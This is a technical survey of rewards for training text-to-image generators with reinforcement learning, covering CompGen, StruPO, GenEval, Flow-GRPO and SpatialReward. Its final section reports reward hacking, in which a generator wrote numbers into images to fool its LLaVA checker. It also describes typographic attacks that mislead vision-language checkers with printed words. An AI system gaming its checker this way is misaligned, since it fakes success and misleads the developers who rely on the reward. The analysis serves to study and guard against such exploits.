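*Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (CVPR 2026) introduced CompGen, which also starts from sampled graphs and controls their difficulty. One of its captions describes an apple and a brown dog, with the dog to the right of a tiny white cat. CompGen turns this into ten yes-or-no questions: three about whether the objects are present, three about attributes, one about the relation and three about whether there is only one of each object. LLaVA-v1.6-13B answers them, and the reward is the average probability of "yes". The average includes questions about absent objects, so a picture without a dog may still get some credit for the dog's colour.

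CompGen defines the difficulty of a graph with |O| objects, |A| attributes and |R| relations as

difficulty = |O| · max(1, |A|/|O|) · max(1, |R|/|O|)

The supplement to *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* gives the example "a white rabbit is eating a fresh carrot under a tree heavy with apples", which has four objects, two attributes and three relations. Neither the ratio of attributes to objects nor that of relations to objects exceeds one, so the difficulty is 4. Four objects with no attributes or relations would get the same score, though they are surely easier to draw. The difficulty can even fall when a scene gains an object. Three objects with six attributes and four relations have difficulty 3 · 2 · 4/3 = 8, but adding a fourth object with no attributes or relations lowers this to 4 · 1.5 · 1 = 6.

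To find a graph of the required difficulty, the program starts with one to three objects and repeatedly proposes adding or deleting an element. It always accepts a change that brings the difficulty closer to the target range. It accepts a change that moves the difficulty further away by d with probability exp(−d/τ), and it lowers τ over time so that it explores widely at first and accepts fewer such changes later. For difficulties above 7, the search succeeded within 100 proposals in 91.5% of trials. A greedy search that accepted only improvements succeeded in 84.1%, but it found 37 distinct combinations of object, attribute and relation counts, compared with CompGen's 130.

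The training set had 10,000 prompts spread evenly over difficulties 1 to 10. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 54.90% to 66.62% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 63.66% to 71.27% for the autoregressive SimpleAR. The paper reports these gains as 11.72% and 7.61%, meaning percentage points.

Three of the benchmarks, TIFA, DPG-Bench and one based on the Davidsonian Scene Graph, also have a vision-language model answer questions about the picture. A generator could do well on these partly by learning to produce images that such models score highly. GenEval uses an object detector instead, and scores on it rose by 11.80 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10.24 for SimpleAR, so the improvement is unlikely to be mostly an artefact of the question format. The paper relies on sample pictures to show visual quality.

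SimpleAR started from the same GenEval and DPG-Bench scores in both training studies, so the results are roughly comparable. CompGen brought it to 63.2% on GenEval and 81.2% on DPG-Bench, and Generate Any Scene brought it to 61% and 80.5%. CompGen had a much larger checker and used probabilities, either of which may explain its higher scores.

### What the curriculum adds

CompGen compared three ways of ordering the training prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training in random order raised the GenEval score from 42% to a peak of 52.1%. Going from easy to hard reached 53.8%, and a smoother schedule, which drew prompts from a bell curve that moved gradually towards harder ones, reached 54.6%. So about ten points came from training on the reward and up to 2.5 from the order. The scores declined slowly after their peaks.

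The paper also describes the schedule as a weight on the reward. As written, the weights for the difficulty levels add up to one and multiply the same score, so they leave the reward unchanged. A weight that differed between prompts would cancel too, because GRPO compares only images generated from the same prompt. The schedule's effect must therefore come from which prompts the model is trained on at each stage.

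The range of difficulty mattered far more than the order. Training on 10,000 prompts from levels 1 to 3 gave an average of 40.85% over the five benchmarks, and 10,000 from levels 8 to 10 gave 42.38%, both well below the model's 54.90% before any reward training. According to the paper, this is because easy prompts don't prepare the model for complex ones and hard prompts make it forget. But a lack of preparation can't explain why training on easy prompts lowered the TIFA score from 78.67% to 48.64%. That training must have damaged an ability the model already had.

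### The choice of checker

*Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* also repeats the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four different checkers, and with a single VQAScore question about the whole caption instead of one question for each element. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIFA | T2I-CompBench | Davidsonian Scene Graph | Average |
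|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 62.2 | 78.7 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| One question, LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 44.0 | 73.4 | 80.2 | 36.4 | 73.2 | 61.4 |
| Element questions, InstructBLIP | 42.0 | 64.0 | 76.3 | 39.2 | 64.6 | 57.2 |
| Element questions, CLIP-FlanT5-XXL | 45.1 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 31.6 | 73.7 | 60.6 |
| Element questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 49.2 | 74.5 | 84.8 | 37.4 | 76.0 | 64.4 |
| Element questions, LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 53.9 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 37.7 | 77.2 | 66.6 |

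With the same checker, element questions beat the single question by 5.2 points on average and by almost 10 on GenEval. This is better evidence for splitting up the caption than the comparison with CLIP, because the checker doesn't change. But the choice of checker made a larger difference, with 9.4 points between the best and worst. Element questions also didn't make up for a weak checker, since one question to LLaVA-v1.6 did better than a full set of element questions to InstructBLIP or CLIP-FlanT5.

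The paper concludes that better vision-language models make better rewards. That is probably right in general, and the results for the two versions of LLaVA are consistent with it. However, the comparison doesn't measure how accurately each checker answers the questions, so it can't show how much a given gain in accuracy improves the reward.

Training with InstructBLIP gave results unlike the others. It left the GenEval score unchanged and lowered the TIFA score, but produced the highest T2I-CompBench score in the comparison. T2I-CompBench scores attributes with BLIP, an earlier model from the same family as InstructBLIP, so the generator may have learned to raise scores from that family of models more than to follow captions.

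### Training a prompt editor instead

*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (October 2026) uses an element-wise reward to train a small language model, StruPO, rather than the image generator. StruPO edits the user's prompt by deleting, reordering and inserting words. For each of 24,000 prompts, it proposes four versions, the generator draws three pictures from each, and GRPO compares their average rewards. Averaging makes it less likely that one lucky picture will make a bad edit look good.

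The reward has a structural part, an aesthetic score and a CLIP score. For the structural part, the GLIP detector gives a confidence that each object is present. To check a relation, the program crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing both objects, which leaves out most of the other content, and takes BLIP's probability of "yes" for the triple. The queries keep attributes attached to their objects, as in "gold crown", which breaks the rule of one fact per question. Removing attributes from the reward's queries lowered a separate measure of attribute accuracy from 0.54 to 0.51.

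Removing the structural part altogether lowered the share of relations found in the pictures from 69.6% to 61.1% and slightly improved the aesthetic score. Those percentages come from the same detectors as the reward, but human judges also favored the editor as a whole. Fifteen annotators compared StruPO's pictures with those from Promptist, an earlier prompt editor, on 2,000 prompts. They judged StruPO's more faithful to the prompt in 36% of cases and Promptist's in 27%, with ties in the rest. StruPO's lead was 9 points overall and 16 points on prompts with three or more relations.

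The study also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself on the same reward with DPOK, a policy-gradient method from 2023.

| Method | Relations found | TIFA | Aesthetic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator | 64.7% | 0.762 | 0.66 |
| Prompt editor | 69.6% | 0.789 | 0.63 |

Each method used 100 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, but the editor had already had 80 hours of ordinary training on pairs of prompts. DPOK also predates the GRPO methods that made fine-tuning much faster, so the result doesn't show that editing prompts beats training generators.

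A prompt editor can work with a generator it wasn't trained on. StruPO, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5, raised the share of relations found in pictures from FLUX.1-dev to 62.4%, compared with 46.0% when only a fixed list of style words was added to the prompt. But editing the prompt can't give a generator new abilities, so it won't help if the generator fails to follow "left of" however the prompt is worded.

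### Combining the answers

CompGen and Generate Any Scene both average over the questions. For the caption about the apple, the dog and the cat, putting the dog on the wrong side lowers the reward by a tenth. Leaving out the cat lowers it by half, because the image then fails the questions about the cat's presence, two attributes, number and position relative to the dog. Relations can make up a larger share of the elements. In the 160 captions that Cho and colleagues annotated by hand, they made up 24.3%, including actions such as kicking, though any single relation in a long caption still has little effect on the reward.

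GRPO partly makes up for the relation's small weight. If three pictures in a group fail only on the relation and the fourth is correct, their rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. The correct picture gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the rewards were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The small weight still matters when other elements vary as well. Suppose two pictures have only the dog on the wrong side, and two have the dog in the right place but no apple. The rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and training makes the pictures with the misplaced dog more likely. If the apple's presence is unrelated to the dog's position, its effect averages out over many groups, but the relation's signal is weak compared with everything else that varies. A model trained this way will probably learn to include the objects before it learns to place them correctly.

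The geometric mean is less forgiving of a single failure. It multiplies the K probabilities and takes the Kth root:

geometric mean = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_K)^(1/K)

An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 if every answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The table compares the rules for ten questions, where a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Probabilities of "yes" | Average | Geometric mean | All or nothing |
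|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.99 for nine, 0.1 for the relation | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.99 for nine, 0.001 for the relation | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 for seven, 0.1 for three others | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0 |

A picture that is probably right throughout can have the same average score as one with a clear mistake in the relation. The geometric mean is lower for the picture with the mistake, and it rises most when a given increase in probability goes to the weakest element. Doubling any one probability multiplies the geometric mean by the same factor, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 helps as much as going from 0.5 to 1. With the average, the smaller step adds only a fifth as much.

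The drawback of the geometric mean is that it is very sensitive to the checker's confidence. One probability of 0.001 lowers the score as much as three of 0.1, and the reward halves if the checker is confidently wrong about a correct picture. StruPO's structural reward averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the logarithm of their geometric mean, and clips them to limit this effect. With a floor of 0.1, for instance, the picture in the third row would score 0.79, like the one in the second.

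T2I-CompBench multiplies its attribute probabilities instead of taking their geometric mean. For a given prompt, both methods rank images in the same order, but they spread the scores differently, so GRPO would compute different advantages.

All-or-nothing scoring is closest to what a user wants, which is a picture with everything right. GenEval scores each prompt this way. Its usefulness as a reward depends heavily on how good the generator already is. If each of ten elements is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.6% of pictures are fully correct, and 86% of groups of 24 pictures contain no correct one. At 85% per element, almost 20% of pictures are correct and nearly every group contains at least one. All-or-nothing scoring also amplifies the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly answers "no" to 5% of questions, a perfect picture passes all ten only 60% of the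 time, while the average of its ten answers would still be about 0.95.

CompGen's experiments vary the checker, the prompts and the number of questions, but every version with element questions uses the plain average. A milder change would average within each kind of question first, then across the kinds. For the apple, the dog and the cat, a misplaced dog would then remove a quarter of the reward instead of a tenth, and one confident mistake by the checker couldn't remove more than a quarter.

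## Checking objects, colours and positions with detectors

A program can check whether the dog is to the right of the cat by finding both animals with an object detector and comparing their coordinates, rather than by asking a vision-language model. The detector outputs a box, a class name and a confidence for each object it finds, and the program applies fixed rules to these outputs to check each element of the scene graph. Flow-GRPO used a reward of this kind to raise its GenEval score from 63% to 95%.

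### GenEval's rules

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) builds its prompts from six templates. They cover one object, two different objects, two to four of the same object, one object in a given colour, two objects in different colours, and one object above, below, left of or right of another. Each prompt comes with a machine-readable list of what the image must contain. For "a photo of a red bicycle", the list has one entry, with the class "bicycle", the count 1 and the colour "red". This is a scene graph with one object and two attributes. The graph for a position prompt has two objects and one relation triple, and no GenEval graph is larger. No template combines colours with a position, so GenEval's templates can't produce even the caption about the brown dog and the white cat.

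The detector, Mask2Former, recognises the 80 kinds of everyday object in the photo dataset COCO. An object is considered present if the detector finds it with a confidence of at least 0.3. For counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tends to add low-confidence boxes when a picture contains several objects of the same kind. Raising the threshold improved agreement with people on counts from 0.37 to 0.65 in Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

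To check a colour, the program crops the picture to the object's box, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to classify the object as one of ten colours. On prompts with two coloured objects, CLIP's classifications of the whole picture agreed with people's no better than chance (kappa 0.01). With the crop and the grey background, kappa rose to 0.49. CLIP can recognize colours, and the detector restricts it to the right object.

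For positions, the program compares the centres of the boxes. The dog is to the right of the cat if

x_dog > x_cat + 0.1 · (w_dog + w_cat)

where x is the horizontal position of a box's centre and w is its width. If the dog's box is 300 pixels wide and the cat's is 200, the dog's centre must be more than 50 pixels further right. Without this margin, two overlapping animals would count as left and right of each other when people see no clear order. The program tests the vertical direction separately, so a dog that is lower and further right satisfies both "below" and "right of".

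Ghosh and colleagues compared these rules with the judgments of five annotators on each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with an annotator 83% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore, with the best threshold for each skill, agreed with annotators 80% of the time overall but only 68% on positions, where GenEval reached 82%. However, GenEval passed at most 13% of position images from the sources in this study, so the test mainly measured how well the rules reject wrong pictures. A reward for an improving model must also recognize correct ones. Among the known faults, the colour check may pick up the background when an object has holes, overlapping objects of the same kind can end up in a single box, and clip art looks unlike the detector's training photographs.

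### From a benchmark to a reward

An earlier detector reward was simpler. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, averaged the detector's confidence over the objects in the prompt:

r(x₀, c) = (1 / |o|) · Σ d(o, x₀)

Here |o| is the number of objects and d(o, x₀) is the detector's confidence that object o is in the picture. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on over a million prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado", which paired objects from a list of 450. On new samples, the average confidence rose from 0.094 to 0.221 for these objects and from 0.102 to 0.231 for objects held out of training. The model had therefore become better at including two objects in general, as measured by the detector that supplied the reward. But neither the reward nor the prompts covered colours, numbers of objects or which side each object was on.

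Flow-GRPO's reward checks all three. Unlike the GenEval benchmark, it gives partial credit. Zhang and Liu worked out the exact formula from the released code, which averages these credits:

- Each requested object earns 1 − |n − n*| / n*, where n* is the number requested and n is the number found.
- Each colour earns the share of the requested objects that have it.
- A relation earns 1 if it holds. If it fails, the code adds a 0 and an extra 1 to the list of credits.

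The table applies this to "a photo of a dog right of a cat". The last column shows how often images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before reward training, fell into each group on GenEval's 100 position prompts.

| Picture | Reward | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| One dog to the right of one cat | 1 | 15.7% |
| One dog and one cat, arranged differently | 0.75 | 24.3% |
| One animal missing or doubled | 0.33 | 38.3% |
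| Two or more counting errors | 0 or less | 21.7% |

Adding a missing cat raises the reward by 0.42, but moving it to the correct side adds only 0.25. Without the extra 1 in the code, a wrong arrangement would score 0.67 and both steps would add the same amount. The relation score is all-or-nothing, so a dog that is almost far enough to the right scores no higher than one on the wrong side.

The reward also penalizes a second dog, which a plain scene graph with no counts can't do. Except on counting prompts, GenEval's official score allows any number of extra copies of a requested object, so an image of three books and two laptops passes for "a book and a laptop". When Zhang and Liu scored the same images both ways, the official rule passed 64% of the original model's images and 94% of the trained model's, while a strict rule requiring the maximum reward passed 51% and 91%. The official score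 therefore understates the improvement, because 13% of the original model's images failed the strict rule only because of extra objects, compared with under 3% of the trained model's.

### Flow-GRPO's results

Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts from GenEval's templates and removed the benchmark's own prompts, including versions with the two objects in the other order. They weighted the mix towards skills on which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was weak. Out of every 17 prompts, 7 asked for a position, 5 for a count and 3 for two coloured objects, and none asked for a single object. These are the official scores:

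| Skill | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 100% |
| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Colours | 81% | 92% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Two coloured objects | 52% | 86% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% |

GPT-4o's image generator scored 84% overall. A run without the KL penalty also reached 95%, though with clearly worse image quality.

The same detector supplied both the reward and the test scores, so results on other benchmarks matter. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, the trained model's score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its score for numbers from 0.593 to 0.675. Its texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724. The model was trained on counts of two to four, but its success on prompts for five or six objects also rose, from 13% to 48%. Memorizing the templates would not easily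 explain these gains.

Later methods have little room to improve GenEval scores. *PromptRL* (2026) reports a score of 97%, though it lists Flow-GRPO at 92%. *EPIC* treats the benchmark as a secondary measure, partly for this reason.

### SpatialReward

GenEval's rules work only when the prompt fits a template and the relation can be checked by comparing the centres of two bounding boxes. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to free-form captions and harder relations, such as "inside".

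Their reward first uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to turn the caption into a list of things the image must show and a list of things it must not show, such as a dog when the caption says "no dog". To train this parser, they assembled about 100,000 structured descriptions and had GPT-4o write a caption for each, so the correct output was known in advance.

Specialized models then check the individual requirements. An object detector counts the objects, and the credit for a count is exp(−|n − n*|), where n is the detected number and n* the requested number. A count that is off by one scores 0.37, and a count that is off by two scores 0.14. Other models estimate which way an object faces and which of two objects is nearer. For lettering, the program scores how closely the text matches the request and multiplies that score by the share of the text's box that lies inside the right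 object, so a correct word on the wrong sign scores zero.

Finally, Qwen2.5-VL takes the boxes and the earlier scores as input, generates written reasoning about whether each relation holds, and scores the relation. The reward is the sum of the scores for what the caption requires, minus the sum of those for what it forbids.

The paper compares this reward with others by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward, using the same 100,000 prompts and settings. It also introduces SpatRelBench, a benchmark of about 2,000 entries that test complex arrangements, orientation, depth, and the position and number of pieces of text.

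| Reward | GenEval, overall | GenEval, position | SpatRelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| PickScore | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| ImageReward | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| SpatialReward | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The orientation score rose from 0.07 to 0.26, so the trained model still gets about three in four of those requests wrong. ImageReward did surprisingly well on positions, given that Ba and colleagues, who used other prompts and a different training method, got almost no improvement on GenEval with it.

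Removing the detectors from the reward lowered the GenEval score from 95.2% to 70.3%. Removing the written reasoning lowered it only to 94.2%, but cut the SpatRelBench score from 37.1% to 27.9%. Simple rules seem to be enough for left and right, while the reasoning helps with relations that bounding boxes describe poorly. Removing the list of forbidden content lowered the GenEval score to 90.5% and the SpatRelBench score to 25.9%. The paper doesn't explain why the full method scores 37.1% on SpatRelBench in this ablation but 42% in the main comparison.

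Zhou and colleagues also had people judge the spatial relations in 500 images from GPT-4o. SpatialReward agreed with them 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the next best reward and 68% for CLIPScore, but it was still wrong about one image in five. SpatRelBench also relies on specialized models, so some of the gain on it may come from images that suit such models.

Training raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.76 to 0.97. The 0.76 baseline is uncertain, because the paper reports a position score of 0.67 for the model before training, while Liu and colleagues report 0.22.

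Some newer work on stronger generators uses vision-language models instead of detectors. *CAST* has Qwen3-VL-8B score each element separately. On the hardest GenEval 2 prompts, the gains for its two generators were 1.9 and 3.1 times those from Flow-GRPO with the same scores combined into one number.

### What one trained image is worth

Where training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, a user could get much of the benefit by generating several images with the original model and keeping the best. Zhang and Liu measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k images is correct. If m out of n sampled images are correct,

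pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 4 of 32 images are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 70%.

They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with the published Flow-GRPO version. Both models started from the same noise, and the strict rule was applied to the images. For each skill, they looked for the smallest k at which the original model's pass@k reached the trained model's pass@1. If 32 images or fewer are enough and pass@32 rises by at most two points, they call the gain sharpening. If 32 images are not enough, they call it unlocking.

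| Skill | Original, one image | Original, best of 32 | Trained, one image | Original images needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| Two coloured objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | more than 32 |

Training sharpened the first four skills. Two coloured objects are a mixed case. The original model matches the trained model's single-image success rate when given 8 images, but training also raised pass@32 from 90% to 98%. Training unlocked positions, since even with 128 attempts per prompt the original model solved only 89% of the position prompts, less than the trained model solved with a single image.

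Averaged over the whole benchmark, it takes 31 images from the original model to match one from the trained model, but this average doesn't describe any individual skill well. Positions account for 35% of the total gain. If the original model generates 8 images and the detector chooses the best, this recovers 90% of the gain on the other five skills and 41% on positions.

On the four sharpened skills, the original model could already solve 347 of the 353 prompts within 32 attempts, so training had almost nothing left to unlock. A separate Flow-GRPO model, trained to draw requested text, had more room to improve and showed both sharpening and unlocking. Its success rate rose from 19% to 64%, and it rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the original model had never got right in 32 attempts.

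### Why positions are different

The original model failed 31 of the position prompts in all 32 attempts. With 128 attempts, it solved 20 of those 31 at least once, so most were very hard for it rather than impossible. But the trained model did just as well on the other 11, with a success rate of 92%.

The pattern across prompts is stronger evidence that training did more than raise the success rate on prompts the original model could already solve. If that were all it did, the trained model should do much better on prompts the original sometimes solved than on those it never solved.

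| Original successes in 32 attempts | Trained model, position | Trained model, other skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |

On the other skills, the success rate after training depends heavily on the rate before. On positions it hardly depends on it at all.

The original model could draw the objects in the 31 hard prompts but arranged them badly. Both objects appeared in 28% of its images, and only 5% of those had the requested arrangement. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the 32 images for that prompt, but the dog was never to the right of the tie. Across the 31 prompts, when the trained model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

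In Zhang and Liu's explanation, the model can learn only from differences between the images in a group. The network sets the mean of each denoising step, but the amount of random noise is fixed, so the model can't search more widely when every attempt fails. Across all skills, the original model never solved 47 prompts, but on 45 of them its images still received at least two different rewards, so it could learn something even from failed groups, such as including both objects.

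The arrangement itself has to come from other prompts, through the shared weights. A small training step on prompt c changes the log-probability of a denoising path τ′ for another prompt c′ by approximately

η · ∇log p(τ′ | c′) · ∇J(c)

where η is the step size and J(c) is the expected reward on prompt c. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from c makes the path more likely as well. This should happen when both prompts fail for the same reason, but not when the problem is specific to one word, as with the purple bear.

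By this account, unlocking requires a weakness shared by many prompts, some successes to learn from, and enough of these prompts in training. Positions had all three. The original model got positions right 16% of the time, and position prompts made up 41% of the training samples and 62% of the distinct prompts. The account fits the results well, but Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients align. Positions were also the most practised skill and had the most room to improve, so we can't tell from the published model which of these factors mattered most.

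### Objects left out of training

In Zhang and Liu's own training runs, which left out 20 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object, sharpening came first and accounted for almost all of the early rise in reward. One run, which covered all skills and stopped after 14,000 images, raised overall success on new prompts from 51% to 56%, but prompts that the original model had never solved succeeded only 2% of the time.

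The table tracks the longer run on position prompts only. "Practised" means both objects in a prompt were among the 60 kinds used in training, and "new" means neither was.

| Images used in training | All prompts, practised | All prompts, new | Never solved before, practised | Never solved before, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
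| 64,000 | 40% | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% | 41% | 13% |

Success on prompts with one new object was similar to success on prompts with two, and ended at 12% on the never-solved prompts. Training on the exact prompt made no difference. After 78,000 images, success was 53% both on training prompts and on other prompts with practised objects. Only 13 never-solved prompts had practised objects, and only 17 had new ones.

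Zhang and Liu leave open whether more training would close the gap between objects the model trained on and new ones. Results from the original Flow-GRPO paper suggest it mostly would. In that paper, Liu and colleagues also trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on the other 20. Success on positions rose from 26% to 84%, compared with the 99% they reached when the model had trained on all the objects. They used the lenient official rule and did not report the never-solved prompts separately, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

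### Less variety, and a check by people

Training also made images of the same prompt more alike. Zhang and Liu measured the average distance between eight images of a prompt using features from DINOv2, an image encoder. The distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24 overall and from 0.39 to 0.22 on positions, where the trained model tends to repeat one layout. Some of this loss of variety is inevitable, because training removes wrong images, which differ from each other in many ways. But the distance also fell among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24. The fixed noise still gives different starting points, but the trained network turns more of them into similar pictures.

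Zhang and Liu judged every image with the same detector that supplied the reward. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested the same Flow-GRPO model on 398 new prompts and had people label images for each. Their labels showed the same difference between position prompts and other prompts. On prompts without a position, the original model produced at least one correct image in its first three about as often as the trained model produced a correct image in a single try. On position prompts, the original model produced at least one correct image in eight for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

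Here too, whether a prompt counted as unlocked depended on the number of attempts. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original had failed in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved half of them, though few users would generate that many images to get one that matched their prompt.

Someone also has to choose the best image, so Bhatnagar had a vision-language model pick from 16 of the original model's images. In two separate checks, people rated its choices 5.5 and 6.5 points less accurate than single images from the trained model. In the first check, a detector similar to the one used for the reward measured a gap about twice as large, because it wrongly rejected more of the original model's correct images than of the trained model's. A second vision-language model found no gap, because it accepted more of the picker's mistakes.

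## Images that score well because the checker is wrong

In their DDPO paper, Black and colleagues also trained a model on prompts of the form "n animals", with the same reward based on LLaVA's descriptions. The model learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and LLaVA's descriptions gave the written number as the count. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. The paper's sample pictures show that this happened, but the paper doesn't report how often.

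### How far checkers trust writing

A typographic attack is misleading writing in an image that changes a model's answer about that image. Vision-language models learn to read because writing is often good evidence of what a photograph shows, such as the name on a shop or the label on a bottle, but they can't reliably recognize misleading writing. Usually a person adds the writing on purpose. In the DDPO experiment nobody did, and training reinforced the writing because it raised the reward.

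*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of an object next to a sticky note that had an unrelated word handwritten on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, the team covered the writing with the note's colour.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
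|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, the version inside LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The two LLaVA models use the same CLIP network to process the image, but the larger one has a bigger language model, which seems to correct much of CLIP's mistake. CompGen used LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which did little better than guessing, as the checker for its reward. A generator trained on that reward could therefore have scored higher by writing "dog" in the image instead of drawing a dog. This is only a possibility, and the test may overstate the risk, because a checker is more likely to choose the written word when it is one of two answers offered than to be misled by it in a yes-or-no question.

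Newer models resist handwritten notes better but still fail on misleading text written for the specific image. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested several models on the same photographs and on another benchmark, where a vision-language model had composed the text for each image.

| Model | Accuracy, handwritten notes | Accuracy, text composed by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 17.1% |
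| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 54.8% |

The benchmarks also differ in their images and questions, so the text doesn't explain the whole gap. But the second benchmark is closer to training, which reinforces whatever writing works on that particular checker. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is also the model SpatialReward uses to reason about relations.

Lu and colleagues then altered the misleading text in 600 images to find out what made it effective. With the text intact, two models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the text or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on images without misleading text. The text also had much less influence when it was unrelated to the question. A generator can therefore mislead the checker with imperfect lettering, such as "sixx", as long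 as the word is legible and relevant to the checker's question.

Some recent commercial models also have this weakness. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), misleading on-screen text in videos succeeded 49.8% of the time against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 56.7% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Image generators now render text much better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did, so this kind of attack would be easier to produce.

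Text printed in an image could fool GenEval's colour check, because the check passes the cropped object to CLIP. The word "purple" printed across a brown suitcase might be enough for the suitcase to be classified as purple. A detector that only draws boxes around objects is probably harder to fool with printed text.

### Why training finds rare mistakes

Suppose a group of 24 pictures for "six turtles" contains none with six turtles, and the checker accepts one because of its writing. If the reward is 1 for that picture and 0 for the others, its advantage is 4.80, while each of the others gets −0.21. In general, when the checker accepts k pictures out of G, each accepted picture gets

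A = √((G − k) / k)

Training pushes harder towards images the checker accepts when such images are rare, whether or not the checker was right. DDPO has this effect because it compares each score with the prompt's running average, so a rare high score stands out.

The advantage shrinks as more pictures in the group contain the writing. When half of them do, those pictures get an advantage of 1 and the rest get −1, which still favours the writing. Once all of them do, every advantage is zero, and nothing in the reward pushes the model back towards drawing the right number.

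Training also generates enough images to run into checker mistakes that a test would miss. The released Flow-GRPO configuration, as Zhang and Liu list it, generates 1,152 images per round. If one image in a thousand fools the checker, about one will do so each round, and a run has many rounds. A test on a thousand images beforehand would find about one case on average, which the tester could easily dismiss.

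Checker errors do more harm when the model rarely gets the prompt right. If 10% of pictures are correct and another 1% fool the checker, ten of every eleven accepted pictures are correct. If only 0.1% are correct and 1% still fool the checker, ten of every eleven are wrong. Checker errors therefore do the most harm on the skills that most need training. This may be why DDPO's training on counting prompts went wrong, since the model probably rarely drew exactly six turtles.

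The checker's mistakes must also have something in common for the model to exploit them. Random errors mostly average out because the wrongly accepted images share no feature that the model could learn. Writing a number in the image is a feature it can learn, and it works for both turtles and lions. Success on one prompt can then carry over to others through the shared weights, as success on spatial relations did in Flow-GRPO.

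### The purple bear

In the second error observed in training, the checker failed images that were correct, or at least defensible. Before reward training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy. GenEval's detector has separate classes for bears and teddy bears, and it classified the toy as a teddy bear, so the images failed. When Zhang and Liu rescored them with "teddy bear" as the requested object, all of them passed.

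The table shows how many images the detector accepted from the original model and from two published Flow-GRPO models, one trained with the KL penalty and one without. The detector accepted none of the original model's purple bears in 128 attempts.

| Prompt | Original | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purple bear | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| A brown orange | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
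| A white sandwich | 9 of 32 | 27 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
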